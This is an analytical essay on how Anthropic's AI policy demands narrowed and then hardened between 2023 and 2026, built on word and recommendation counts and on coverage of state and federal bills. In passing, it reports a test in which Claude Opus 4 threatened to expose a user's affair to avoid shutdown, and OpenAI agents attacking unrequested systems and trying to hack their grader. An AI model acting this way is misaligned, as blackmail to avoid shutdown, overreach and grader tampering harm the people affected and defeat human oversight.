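Anthropic's demands had already shrunk before the 2024 election, as its statements on California's SB 1047 show. This suggests that it did not change its position only to suit Trump.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. In its earlier form it would have created a state agency to oversee frontier models and let the state's attorney general sue developers over inadequate precautions before any catastrophe. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the California legislature that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it to drop the agency and focus on holding companies responsible when a catastrophe occurred or was imminent. Under its proposal, companies would write and publish their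 own safety plans, and a court could consider the quality of a plan when deciding whether the company was at fault.

Anthropic argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe detailed precautions. It had raised a similar worry about static standards in 2023, but it had also wanted regulators to be able to step in before release. In its SB 1047 letter, Anthropic argued against much of the pre-harm enforcement that such a system needs. The threat of liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst catastrophes, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets.

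Lawmakers accepted many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. His support was lukewarm, but it was for a binding law on catastrophic risk that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on 31 October 2024, five days before the presidential election. It urged governments to act within 18 months and proposed that the law require AI companies to publish responsible scaling policies and risk evaluations of each new generation of models. The government would need some way to check that the companies' statements were true. Anthropic cited risks from misuse in biology and cybersecurity and from the autonomous behaviour of AI systems.

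Here too Anthropic asked for less than in 2023. It did not propose a registry of training runs or a general power to halt a release. Companies would write much of the substance of the rules, and the law would require them to publish their policies and give them reasons to write good ones. But Anthropic still asked for disclosure to be a legal duty, and still cited loss of control as one of the reasons.

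The narrowing happened in two steps. Between June 2023 and October 2024, while Biden was president, Anthropic moved from supporting government approval before release towards supporting compulsory transparency. Between October 2024 and March 2025, across the change of government, it moved from compulsory transparency to encouraging transparency, and dropped the autonomous behaviour of AI from its account of risk. The new administration cannot explain the first step, but it is the most obvious explanation for the second, which took only four months and coincided with more worrying test results.

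Anthropic did cite the October essay in a footnote to its sentence on required testing. The essay's proposal was firmer than the letter's, so the company was not hiding its earlier view, but readers had to follow the reference to find it.

### The commitments that disappeared from the website

Another episode that week seemed to fit this pattern. In July 2023 Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House along with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included security testing before deployment, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

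In November 2024, Anthropic launched a web page that collected 72 promises it had made to various governments and organisations over 16 months, according to Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Anthropic's policy chief hoped the page might start a discussion about industry-wide standards.

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website. The removed commitments included promises to share information on managing risk and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Commitments on sexual abuse imagery remained. The article appeared on 6 March, the day Anthropic filed its letter.

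Clark replied that the removal was unintentional. "This isn't a change in substance", he wrote, adding that Anthropic was working on a fix and still followed the commitments. By their own terms, the commitments should have stayed in effect after the change of president. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and by March 2025 the United States had no such federal regulations.

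Anthropic's later practice mostly supports Clark. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic describes pre-release testing by outside organisations, information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, and research on discriminatory outputs. However, it links its work on safety testing and information sharing to pledges made to the G7 countries and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, not to the 2023 White House commitments.

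The deletion is weak evidence that Anthropic's policy had narrowed. A company can edit a web page carelessly, and Clark immediately answered the complaint in public. The filings are better evidence because Anthropic wrote them for officials and chose what to request. Even if Anthropic kept all its 2023 promises, those promises bound only the companies that had made them, and in 2023 Anthropic had also wanted a law that would bind other companies.

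## How the answer depends on what is counted and what was asked

Some of the disagreement between these readings is about what to count. One person might search Anthropic's filings for words about danger, another might calculate the share of recommendations that concern danger, and a third might look only for legal duties on AI developers. All three could read the same pages carefully and reach different conclusions. The June 2023 comment to NTIA and the March 2025 letter to the White House are short enough to try each method by hand.

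### Counting words

| Word | June 2023 (21 pages) | March 2025 (10 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 1 | 0 |
| Deception | 5 | 0 |
| Biological | 0 | 3 |
| Cyber, including "cybersecurity" | 14 | 3 |
| China or Chinese | 0 | 6 |
| National security | 3 | More than 20 |

The most obvious search term, "catastrophic", appears in neither filing. A search for it would miss Anthropic's concern about catastrophe even in 2023, when the company wanted developers to hold back models that exceeded a risk threshold. The one use of "existential" describes the work of the Alignment Research Center and is not a forecast by Anthropic.

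"Cyber" is the most misleading row. Anthropic used the word 14 times in 2023 (once while quoting a question from NTIA) and three times in 2025, but each filing mentions AI-enabled cyberattack only once. Most of the other 2023 uses are about protecting sensitive data or what AI developers could learn from the computer security industry. The other two uses in 2025 are about threats to the laboratories.

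In one of its three uses of "national security" in 2023, Anthropic justified its proposed registry of training runs partly by warning that frontier models could bring unforeseen risks, "even rising to the level of national security concerns". This supports the view that the company's greater use of the term in 2025 restated an old worry and was not a complete change of subject. It also makes the registry's disappearance harder to excuse, because Anthropic already had a national security argument for it to offer the new administration.

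Anthropic used "biological" more and "deception" less, in keeping with its shift in emphasis from loss of control to misuse. A combined count of "risk words" would hide both changes.

### Counting recommendations

The March letter contains 30 bulleted recommendations in six groups. Anthropic put four under government testing, four under export controls, eight under laboratory security, five under energy, four under government procurement and use of AI, and five under monitoring the economy. The share that concerns frontier risk depends on how many of these groups a reader is willing to include:

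| Groups included | Recommendations | Share of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 4 | 13% |
| Testing and laboratory security | 12 | 40% |
| Testing, laboratory security and export controls | 16 | 53% |
| Testing, laboratory security, export controls and energy | 21 | 70% |

Laboratory security is fairly easy to count as frontier-risk content, since a thief could misuse a stolen model. The argument for counting export controls has more steps, and the argument for counting energy is the weakest.

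Twelve is probably the most defensible of these totals, though it is still generous. Three of the eight security recommendations are about monitoring adversaries' AI, making that work a top intelligence priority, and getting security clearances for company staff. These might help prevent a catastrophe, but only indirectly. Without them the total is nine, or 30%.

Every bullet also has equal weight, so preserving the AI Safety Institute counts no more than adding questions about AI to the Census Bureau's time-use survey. And a count of bullets misses some of Anthropic's most relevant requests, which are in ordinary paragraphs. These include the conditional testing requirement, the export restrictions on model weights and the call for disclosure.

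The 2023 filing is no easier to score. Its summary has 15 points under seven headings, all about scrutinising highly capable AI models or making that scrutiny possible. All 15 could count under a broad definition of frontier-risk content, although some of the research on evaluations would also cover tests for ordinary problems such as social bias. If each recommendation had to name a catastrophic danger, only the one on testing for deception and autonomy would count.

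The 2025 letter scores about as badly under that strict rule. Its four testing recommendations refer to "national security risks" or vulnerabilities in general, and Anthropic named biological weapons only in the surrounding paragraphs. The closest thing to a named danger in the 30 bullets is the proposed study of "control over" highly agentic models.

### Counting binding demands

Counting binding demands on developers requires less judgement about what a policy is for. The 2023 summary contains four such demands: developers must disclose evaluations, test models against a risk threshold and hold back unsafe ones, register large training runs, and submit advanced models to external red teaming.

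The count could also be five, if the duty to hold back a model is treated as a separate demand, or six, if the long-term industry standards that companies "would comply with" are added as well. Counting only the demands that needed no further research leaves two, disclosure and registration. Outside the summary, Anthropic also wanted the law to require secure software development standards for frontier systems.

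None of the 30 recommendations in the March 2025 letter is a binding demand on AI developers, though two come close. The security conditions on federal purchases would apply only to companies that chose to sell to the government. Anthropic also asked for a study of agentic models, which might have led to requirements, but it did not ask for the requirements themselves.

The rest of the letter contains one request that qualifies as a binding demand. Export restrictions on model weights would legally limit what developers could do with their own models, and Anthropic attached no condition about evidence to this request. The sentence about required testing would be a second binding demand if its condition were ignored. The 2023 and 2025 filings therefore contain two each only if 2023 is counted as strictly as possible and 2025 as generously as possible. Under the same rule for both, the number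 of binding demands fell sharply. The one unconditional demand left in 2025 was also of a different kind, since it concerned who could obtain a model and not how carefully a company built or tested it.

All these figures come from one reader's coding. Another reader with the same definitions might well disagree about what counts as laboratory security or how to divide the 2023 demands. The usual check is for two people to code the documents independently and compare their labels, as Carvão and colleagues did with two language models. Without that check, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The fall in binding demands is more reliable than the other results because it appears under most plausible ways of counting.

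Two documents are also weak evidence of a trend. The results would be very different if the 2025 filing under study were Anthropic's April comment on the Diffusion Rule. Its three bulleted recommendations are all about export controls, so the share concerning frontier risk is either zero or 100%, depending on whether export controls count. The comment isn't fully independent evidence either, because Anthropic copied its description of itself and most of its definition of "powerful AI" from the March letter, and two of the three recommendations repeat earlier ones almost word for word.

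### The effect of the question

Companies that answer the same request have the same question, deadline and readers, so differences between their answers mostly reflect the companies. Fortune (2025) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google each wanted two days after the White House deadline. It left out Meta, which had not publicised its proposals, so such comparisons still depend on what companies choose to release.

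Comparing Anthropic in 2023 with Anthropic in 2025 is less conclusive, because a change may reflect the company's views, the question, or the officials who would read the answer. The March and April filings give a rough idea of how much the question alone can change a filing. They went to the same administration less than eight weeks apart, and nothing suggests that Anthropic changed its policy in between. But the April filing answered a Commerce Department question about chip exports. It mentioned China dozens of times, up from six in March, and "biological" once, down from three, and it left out the recommendations on government testing.

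Word counts and shares are therefore poor measures of a change in Anthropic's views when the questions differ. The count of binding demands was steadier, at zero among the bulleted recommendations in both months, and both filings contain the same request for export restrictions on weights.

The 2025 request was also broader. NTIA asked only about accountability in 2023, whereas the National Science Foundation invited comments on all of AI policy in 2025. Fourteen of Anthropic's 30 recommendations are on energy, government use of AI and the economy, which NTIA had given it little reason to discuss. Testing makes up 25% of the other 16, and testing and laboratory security together make up 75%. Much of the apparent dilution of frontier risk in 2025 therefore comes from the broader request.

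A longer list of topics does not explain why Anthropic dropped proposals it had made before. Its 2023 comment is useful here because Anthropic arranged most of it as answers to 11 of NTIA's numbered questions. This makes it possible to see what prompted each proposal and whether the 2025 list offered a similar opening:

| Missing in March 2025 | What NTIA had asked | Nearest topic in the 2025 notice | Does the new question explain the omission? |
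|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for interpretability | How to inform people about how AI tools operate; what government should fund | Explainability; research and development | No |
| Tests for deception | How to match accountability measures to risk | Risks; technical and safety standards | No |
| Antitrust guidance on safety cooperation | Whether contracts and legal rights help or impede accountability | Innovation and competition | No |
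| Whistleblower protections | The same question | Regulation and governance | Largely |
| Registry of training runs | What records developers should keep | Regulation and governance | Partly |
| Halting deployment | How accountability should fit the life of an AI system | Regulation and governance | Partly |

Anthropic had an obvious place to put its proposals on interpretability, antitrust guidance and testing for deception, and it had pages to spare. Interpretability is the clearest case, because the 2025 notice specifically invited comments on "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs" and a research grant imposes no burden on industry. Antitrust guidance would even have suited the administration, because it was meant to remove a legal uncertainty that discouraged companies from cooperating. Testing for deception could have gone into the evaluations that Anthropic was already asking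 NIST to develop.

What was asked is a better excuse for omitting the whistleblower protections. NTIA had asked directly whether nondisclosure agreements impeded the assessment of AI systems, and the White House asked nothing similar. For the registry and the power to halt a release, the strength of the excuse falls in between. The White House notice invited comments on regulation, so Anthropic could have raised both, but the notice also criticized Biden's order, which was a strong hint that officials would not welcome a request for new requirements.

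In 2023, however, Anthropic was willing to go well beyond a question to raise proposals of its own. NTIA's question about records gave examples such as logs, software versions and the selection of data. Anthropic used its answer to propose that developers register training runs with the government before starting them, and to suggest tracking advanced chips.

OpenAI provides a rough check because it also answered both requests. It too proposed registration in 2023 and left it out in 2025. A shared cause probably explains part of the change, such as the new question, the new readers, or the much larger businesses each company had to protect. But a shared cause can't easily explain why OpenAI asked for relief from state safety laws and Anthropic didn't. Two companies are too few to estimate how much shared causes mattered, or how much causes specific to each company did.

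### The October 2025 request

The White House asked a much narrower question that autumn. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 26 September, asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. All six of its questions were about barriers: what they were holding up, which laws caused them, and how agencies could waive, change or clarify them.

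The office argued that many federal rules assume a human operator. They may require a person to supervise a process or to be able to explain a decision. It acknowledged that some of these rules served important purposes and that complete deregulation would not deliver AI's benefits. But it did not provide a list of topics like February's, which included risks and safety standards. If the question determined what companies said, their answers should not have mentioned frontier risk.

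Most of the industry did keep to the question. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reports that the request drew hundreds of comments, in which many industry groups and some think tanks asked the government to override state AI laws, speed up permits for data centres and rely on existing standards. NetChoice, a technology trade association, wanted the government to remove the voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the Biden White House, arguing that they were vaguely worded and duplicated existing law.

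But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, used a consultation about removing requirements to propose a new one. Axios also reported that the group told the office to mandate independent audits of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in lending, employment and criminal justice. These audits have little to do with catastrophic risk. An advocacy group also has less to lose than a company from annoying the White House, so the proposal is better evidence that respondents could ask for new rules than that a company would have found it prudent to do so.

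In its October letter to the office, OpenAI discussed frontier risk within the terms of the question by treating some regulations as obstacles to safety testing. Export law can require a licence before a company shares sensitive technical information with foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States. OpenAI wanted a general authorisation for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so that approved staff could run tests without waiting for licences. It also wanted the government to fund CAISI fully, have it report every year on its evaluations, and exempt from public records requests the sensitive technical data that companies gave CAISI.

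OpenAI's letter also shows the weakness of counting shares. Three of its 21 titled proposals (14%) concern frontier testing, close to the 13% for testing in Anthropic's March letter, so by this measure the two companies gave the subject about equal priority. But one of OpenAI's three proposals would protect companies that worked with CAISI from state laws on frontier model safety, a protection Anthropic had not requested. Counting new binding demands on developers misses this difference too, because neither letter contains any. To detect it, a reader would also have to count requests to remove legal duties.

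Searches by company name and by docket number (OSTP-TECH-2025-0067) found no Anthropic response to the October request, and Axios did not mention one. Anthropic may have responded without publicising it. The only other federal comment letter from 2025 that the searches found was the April one on the Diffusion Rule.

If Anthropic did not reply to the request, that is little evidence of its views on risk. A company with no particular federal rule to complain about had less reason to reply than one that wanted faster permits or protection from state law. But a reply could have addressed risk, since OpenAI used its own to ask for more government testing, which Anthropic had recommended in March.

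## Where the omitted demands went in 2025 and 2026

Within four months of its March 2025 letter, Anthropic was again asking for a law requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. It does not seem to have asked again for mandatory outside testing, or for government power to block a release, until June 2026. This difference in timing helps show whether Anthropic left a demand out of the letter because of who would read it or because its policy had changed.

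### A disclosure law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* on 5 June. He began with a test in which Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model, threatened to reveal a user's affair to stop the user from shutting it down. He asked for a federal law requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do to reduce them. A letter three months earlier had contained very little about loss of control and very few binding demands. Jack Clark raised the same behaviour in testimony to the House select committee on China on 25 June.

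The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. Six days later Anthropic published a detailed alternative. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the law, federal or state, require the largest developers to:

- write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how they assess and reduce unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from "misaligned model autonomy"
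- publish the framework and certify that they follow it
- publish a system card with each new model, summarising the tests, the results and the safeguards

The proposed rules would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply. Anthropic suggested that the rules might cover companies with annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion.

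"Misaligned model autonomy" means loss of control, so this proposal covered both branches of catastrophic risk. It would have bound developers only loosely, because each company would have chosen its own precautions and no official could have rejected them. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because tests go out of date within months. It also pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had similar policies. The law would mainly have stopped companies from withdrawing those policies later.

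Anthropic had wanted much the same information in March, when it asked the White House only to "encourage" companies to share it. It had proposed compulsory disclosure in October 2024 and did so again in June and July 2025, so it is unlikely to have changed its mind twice in eight months. It more likely chose the softer wording in March with that White House in mind. Alternatively, the attempt to ban state laws may have led Anthropic to propose compulsory disclosure again, because anyone who opposed the ban needed a federal alternative to offer.

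Anthropic repeated the demand in its 23 July reply to the White House's AI Action Plan. It wrote that leading developers should meet "basic and publicly-verifiable standards" for managing catastrophic risks, and that it would have liked the plan to do more about this. The reply uses the word "catastrophic" twice, although it is much shorter than the 2023 comment and the March letter, which never use it. Anthropic preferred a single national standard but opposed blocking state action if the federal government did not act.

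In the reply, Anthropic publicly used such language about the same administration's plan, which complicates the idea that it had avoided the language because of who was in office. Anthropic had less to lose by then, because the plan was finished and the Senate had just rejected the ban. Interpretability research is a harder problem for that idea. Anthropic left it out in March 2025, but the administration included it in the plan anyway, along with research on AI control, and Anthropic commended both. Officials' hostility cannot explain why Anthropic left out the interpretability request, since the same officials went on to grant it.

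### California and the charge of regulatory capture

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, and Governor Newsom signed it three weeks later. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. In December, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic said it had long wanted a federal framework but supported SB 53 because developers like itself should be open about how they manage these risks. It also liked the flexibility the law gave companies and the exemption for smaller ones.

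Anthropic supported SB 53 much more warmly than it had SB 1047, but SB 53 is also weaker. It gives California no power to block a model, and neither Anthropic's July proposal nor Amodei's article included such a power. The March letter arguably went further on testing than any of these, because it at least allowed for a legal requirement. The July proposal would only have required companies to describe the tests they chose to run.

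Anthropic's support for state legislation annoyed the White House. In October 2025 Clark published an essay about his fear of AI systems that he thought resembled creatures more than tools. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, responded on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei answered a week later, pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and repeating that Anthropic wanted a federal transparency standard.

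Sacks' attack came seven months after the March letter, so it cannot have influenced the letter, but it shows what a company risked by asking for binding rules. The quarrel continued into 2026. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" to create alarm.

### Anthropic loosens its own policy

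Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 is evidence that it had not privately held to its 2023 position. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to hold back a model if the safeguards for that model's level of capability were not ready. In February it narrowed the conditions, saying it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated the precautions Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

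In 2023 Anthropic wanted the law to make every developer hold back an unsafe model. By February 2026 its own voluntary commitment to do so depended partly on where its rivals were.

Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that, under fixed commitments, requirements of little value can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while the largest risks turn out to be ones nobody had listed. That is a good reason to revise the list, but it does not explain why a delay should depend on who is ahead. A better argument for that condition is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone else's models safer. If Anthropic believed that, it had more reason than before to want a law that bound everyone.

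### Testing and the power to block a model return

Four months later, Anthropic (2026) proposed such a law in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it addressed mainly to the federal government. The law's duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic suggested in 2023, though the financial test would exclude smaller companies.

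The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would have to test for each, publish the results, and issue a report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would also have to start engaging independent evaluators within six months of the law's enactment, and give them access to their most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. The evaluators could publish their disagreements with the company. If a company failed to carry out the tests, an agency could seek penalties that would grow with the company's revenue.

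Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it offered several designs without choosing one. In one version, an agency could bar a company from deploying more models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. Other versions would require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on the findings of an evaluation rather than its own opinion of the risk.

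Several smaller demands from 2023 also reappeared, though the registry of training runs did not. Companies would have to protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. These would include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it did so outside a test and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that companies could share intelligence about biological threats.

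The framework is a published proposal, not a response to a consultation. It therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to make binding demands of the federal government in 2026, but not whether it would include them in a filing to an agency.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic also turned its proposals into a draft bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico obtained a copy in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the government could stop a model only if it might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to be foreseeable and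 imminent.

Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. That is only partly right. Going to court was one of the framework's options, but the draft was weaker in other respects:

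- In June Anthropic suggested that an agency could ban further releases by a company that had skipped an evaluation or used an unqualified evaluator. The power to block a model in the draft depended on imminent danger.
- In June it wanted evaluators with no financial interest in the developer and suggested paying them from a common fund. The draft let laboratories pay them directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
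- In June it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws in exchange for something less.

Safety advocates reacted badly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. One clause gives his argument some support, because it would have barred every federal department and agency except Commerce from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic had a direct interest in that clause, since the administration had put export controls on its Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year. The company could fairly say that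 it wanted protection from arbitrary decisions, which the June framework had also asked for, but the clause would have blocked justified decisions too.

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after long being regarded as the safety-minded laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that by 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the bill.

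### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By then Amodei had gone further in public than the bill did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared loss of control rather than misuse, specifically that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet.

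On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments:** a company must assess a new frontier model's risks each time it begins training it or using it internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders must test frontier models.
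- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders must have roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company's precautions work as described.
- **A speed limit:** for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing:** the government may block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

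The government could block internal training as well as public releases if either posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but his outline did not repeat the draft bill's requirement of imminent harm to more than 50 people. He also wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. In 2024 Anthropic had wanted California to rely mainly on liability after a disaster, but Amodei now wanted both regulation and liability.

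Set against the main demands of 2023, Anthropic's later proposals look like this:

| June 2023 demand | July 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluations | Public | Public, with a risk report every six months | Risk assessments, with serious incidents made public |
| External testing | No | Yes, by an independent evaluator | Yes, by government or licensed testers |
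| Registry of training runs | No | No | No, but a risk assessment at the start of training |
| Power to halt deployment | No | Yes, in one of several forms | Yes, and to halt training |

The November proposals are stronger than the 2023 ones in most respects. In 2023 Anthropic proposed halting the release of a finished model, not its training, and it did not suggest a speed limit or permanent inspectors. The exception is still the registry, which was meant to give the government advance notice of a training run. A company could complete a risk assessment without giving that notice.

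### Criticism of the November plan

Some critics thought the plan was much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) supported the assessments, the testing, the embedded evaluators and the power to block models. But he thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that a domestic law would probably not be enough without an international agreement. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei had rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

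The group also estimated that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland expected this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the legal waiting period generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

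Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but objected that Amodei had asserted without argument that good choices could make the risks very small.

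Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the leading companies might simply want rules that keep out new competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Why the demands left and came back

Amodei explained the earlier restraint in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form the danger would take. A detailed law might have missed the danger, so Anthropic chose transparency to gather evidence for a better law. He added that most officials still saw AI as an ordinary technology, so measures such as transparency laws and chip controls "felt like all that was possible", although he did not think they were enough.

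If the danger was too unclear for strict rules, Anthropic was right not to ask for them, whoever was president. But if strict rules were merely unobtainable, it wanted more than it asked for. Both reasons fit the statements from October 2024 onwards reasonably well. Neither explains the June 2023 comment, which Amodei did not mention. Anthropic asked for much more then, although the danger was even less clear and the politics were no more settled. His account also doesn't explain why the March 2025 letter did not ask for a disclosure law, which he described as the right policy for that time. The best explanation for that omission is still that the letter was written for readers in the White House.

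Changed evidence explains Anthropic's demands in 2026 better than its silence in 2025. Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had shown in the spring that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. In June he still thought measures stricter than testing and blocking would be premature. Three months later, after the OpenAI incident, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. Each escalation followed a specific event, but in 2025 Anthropic's demands had shrunk while its test results grew more worrying.

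Political opportunity probably helped too. Amodei wrote in June that a public backlash had made policymakers "unusually open" to action, and he welcomed an executive order from Trump that gave the government a slightly larger role in AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) noted that the November essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress. The election cannot explain why Anthropic returned to binding demands, since it had done so five months earlier. But the election and the anger of the safety advocates may both help explain why Amodei's terms in November were so much tougher than those of the draft bill six weeks before.

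The commercial explanation is the hardest to test because it can fit almost any position. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needed AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary rate. But if Anthropic wanted rules to protect its position, it also had a reason to ask for them in March 2025, and the rules it later proposed exempt the small firms they would supposedly keep out. Commercial interest more convincingly explains particular terms, such as the draft bill's limits on federal agencies, and the February change to Anthropic's own policy.

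The voluntary measures of November would be better evidence of sincerity if they required sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Those are real sacrifices in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.
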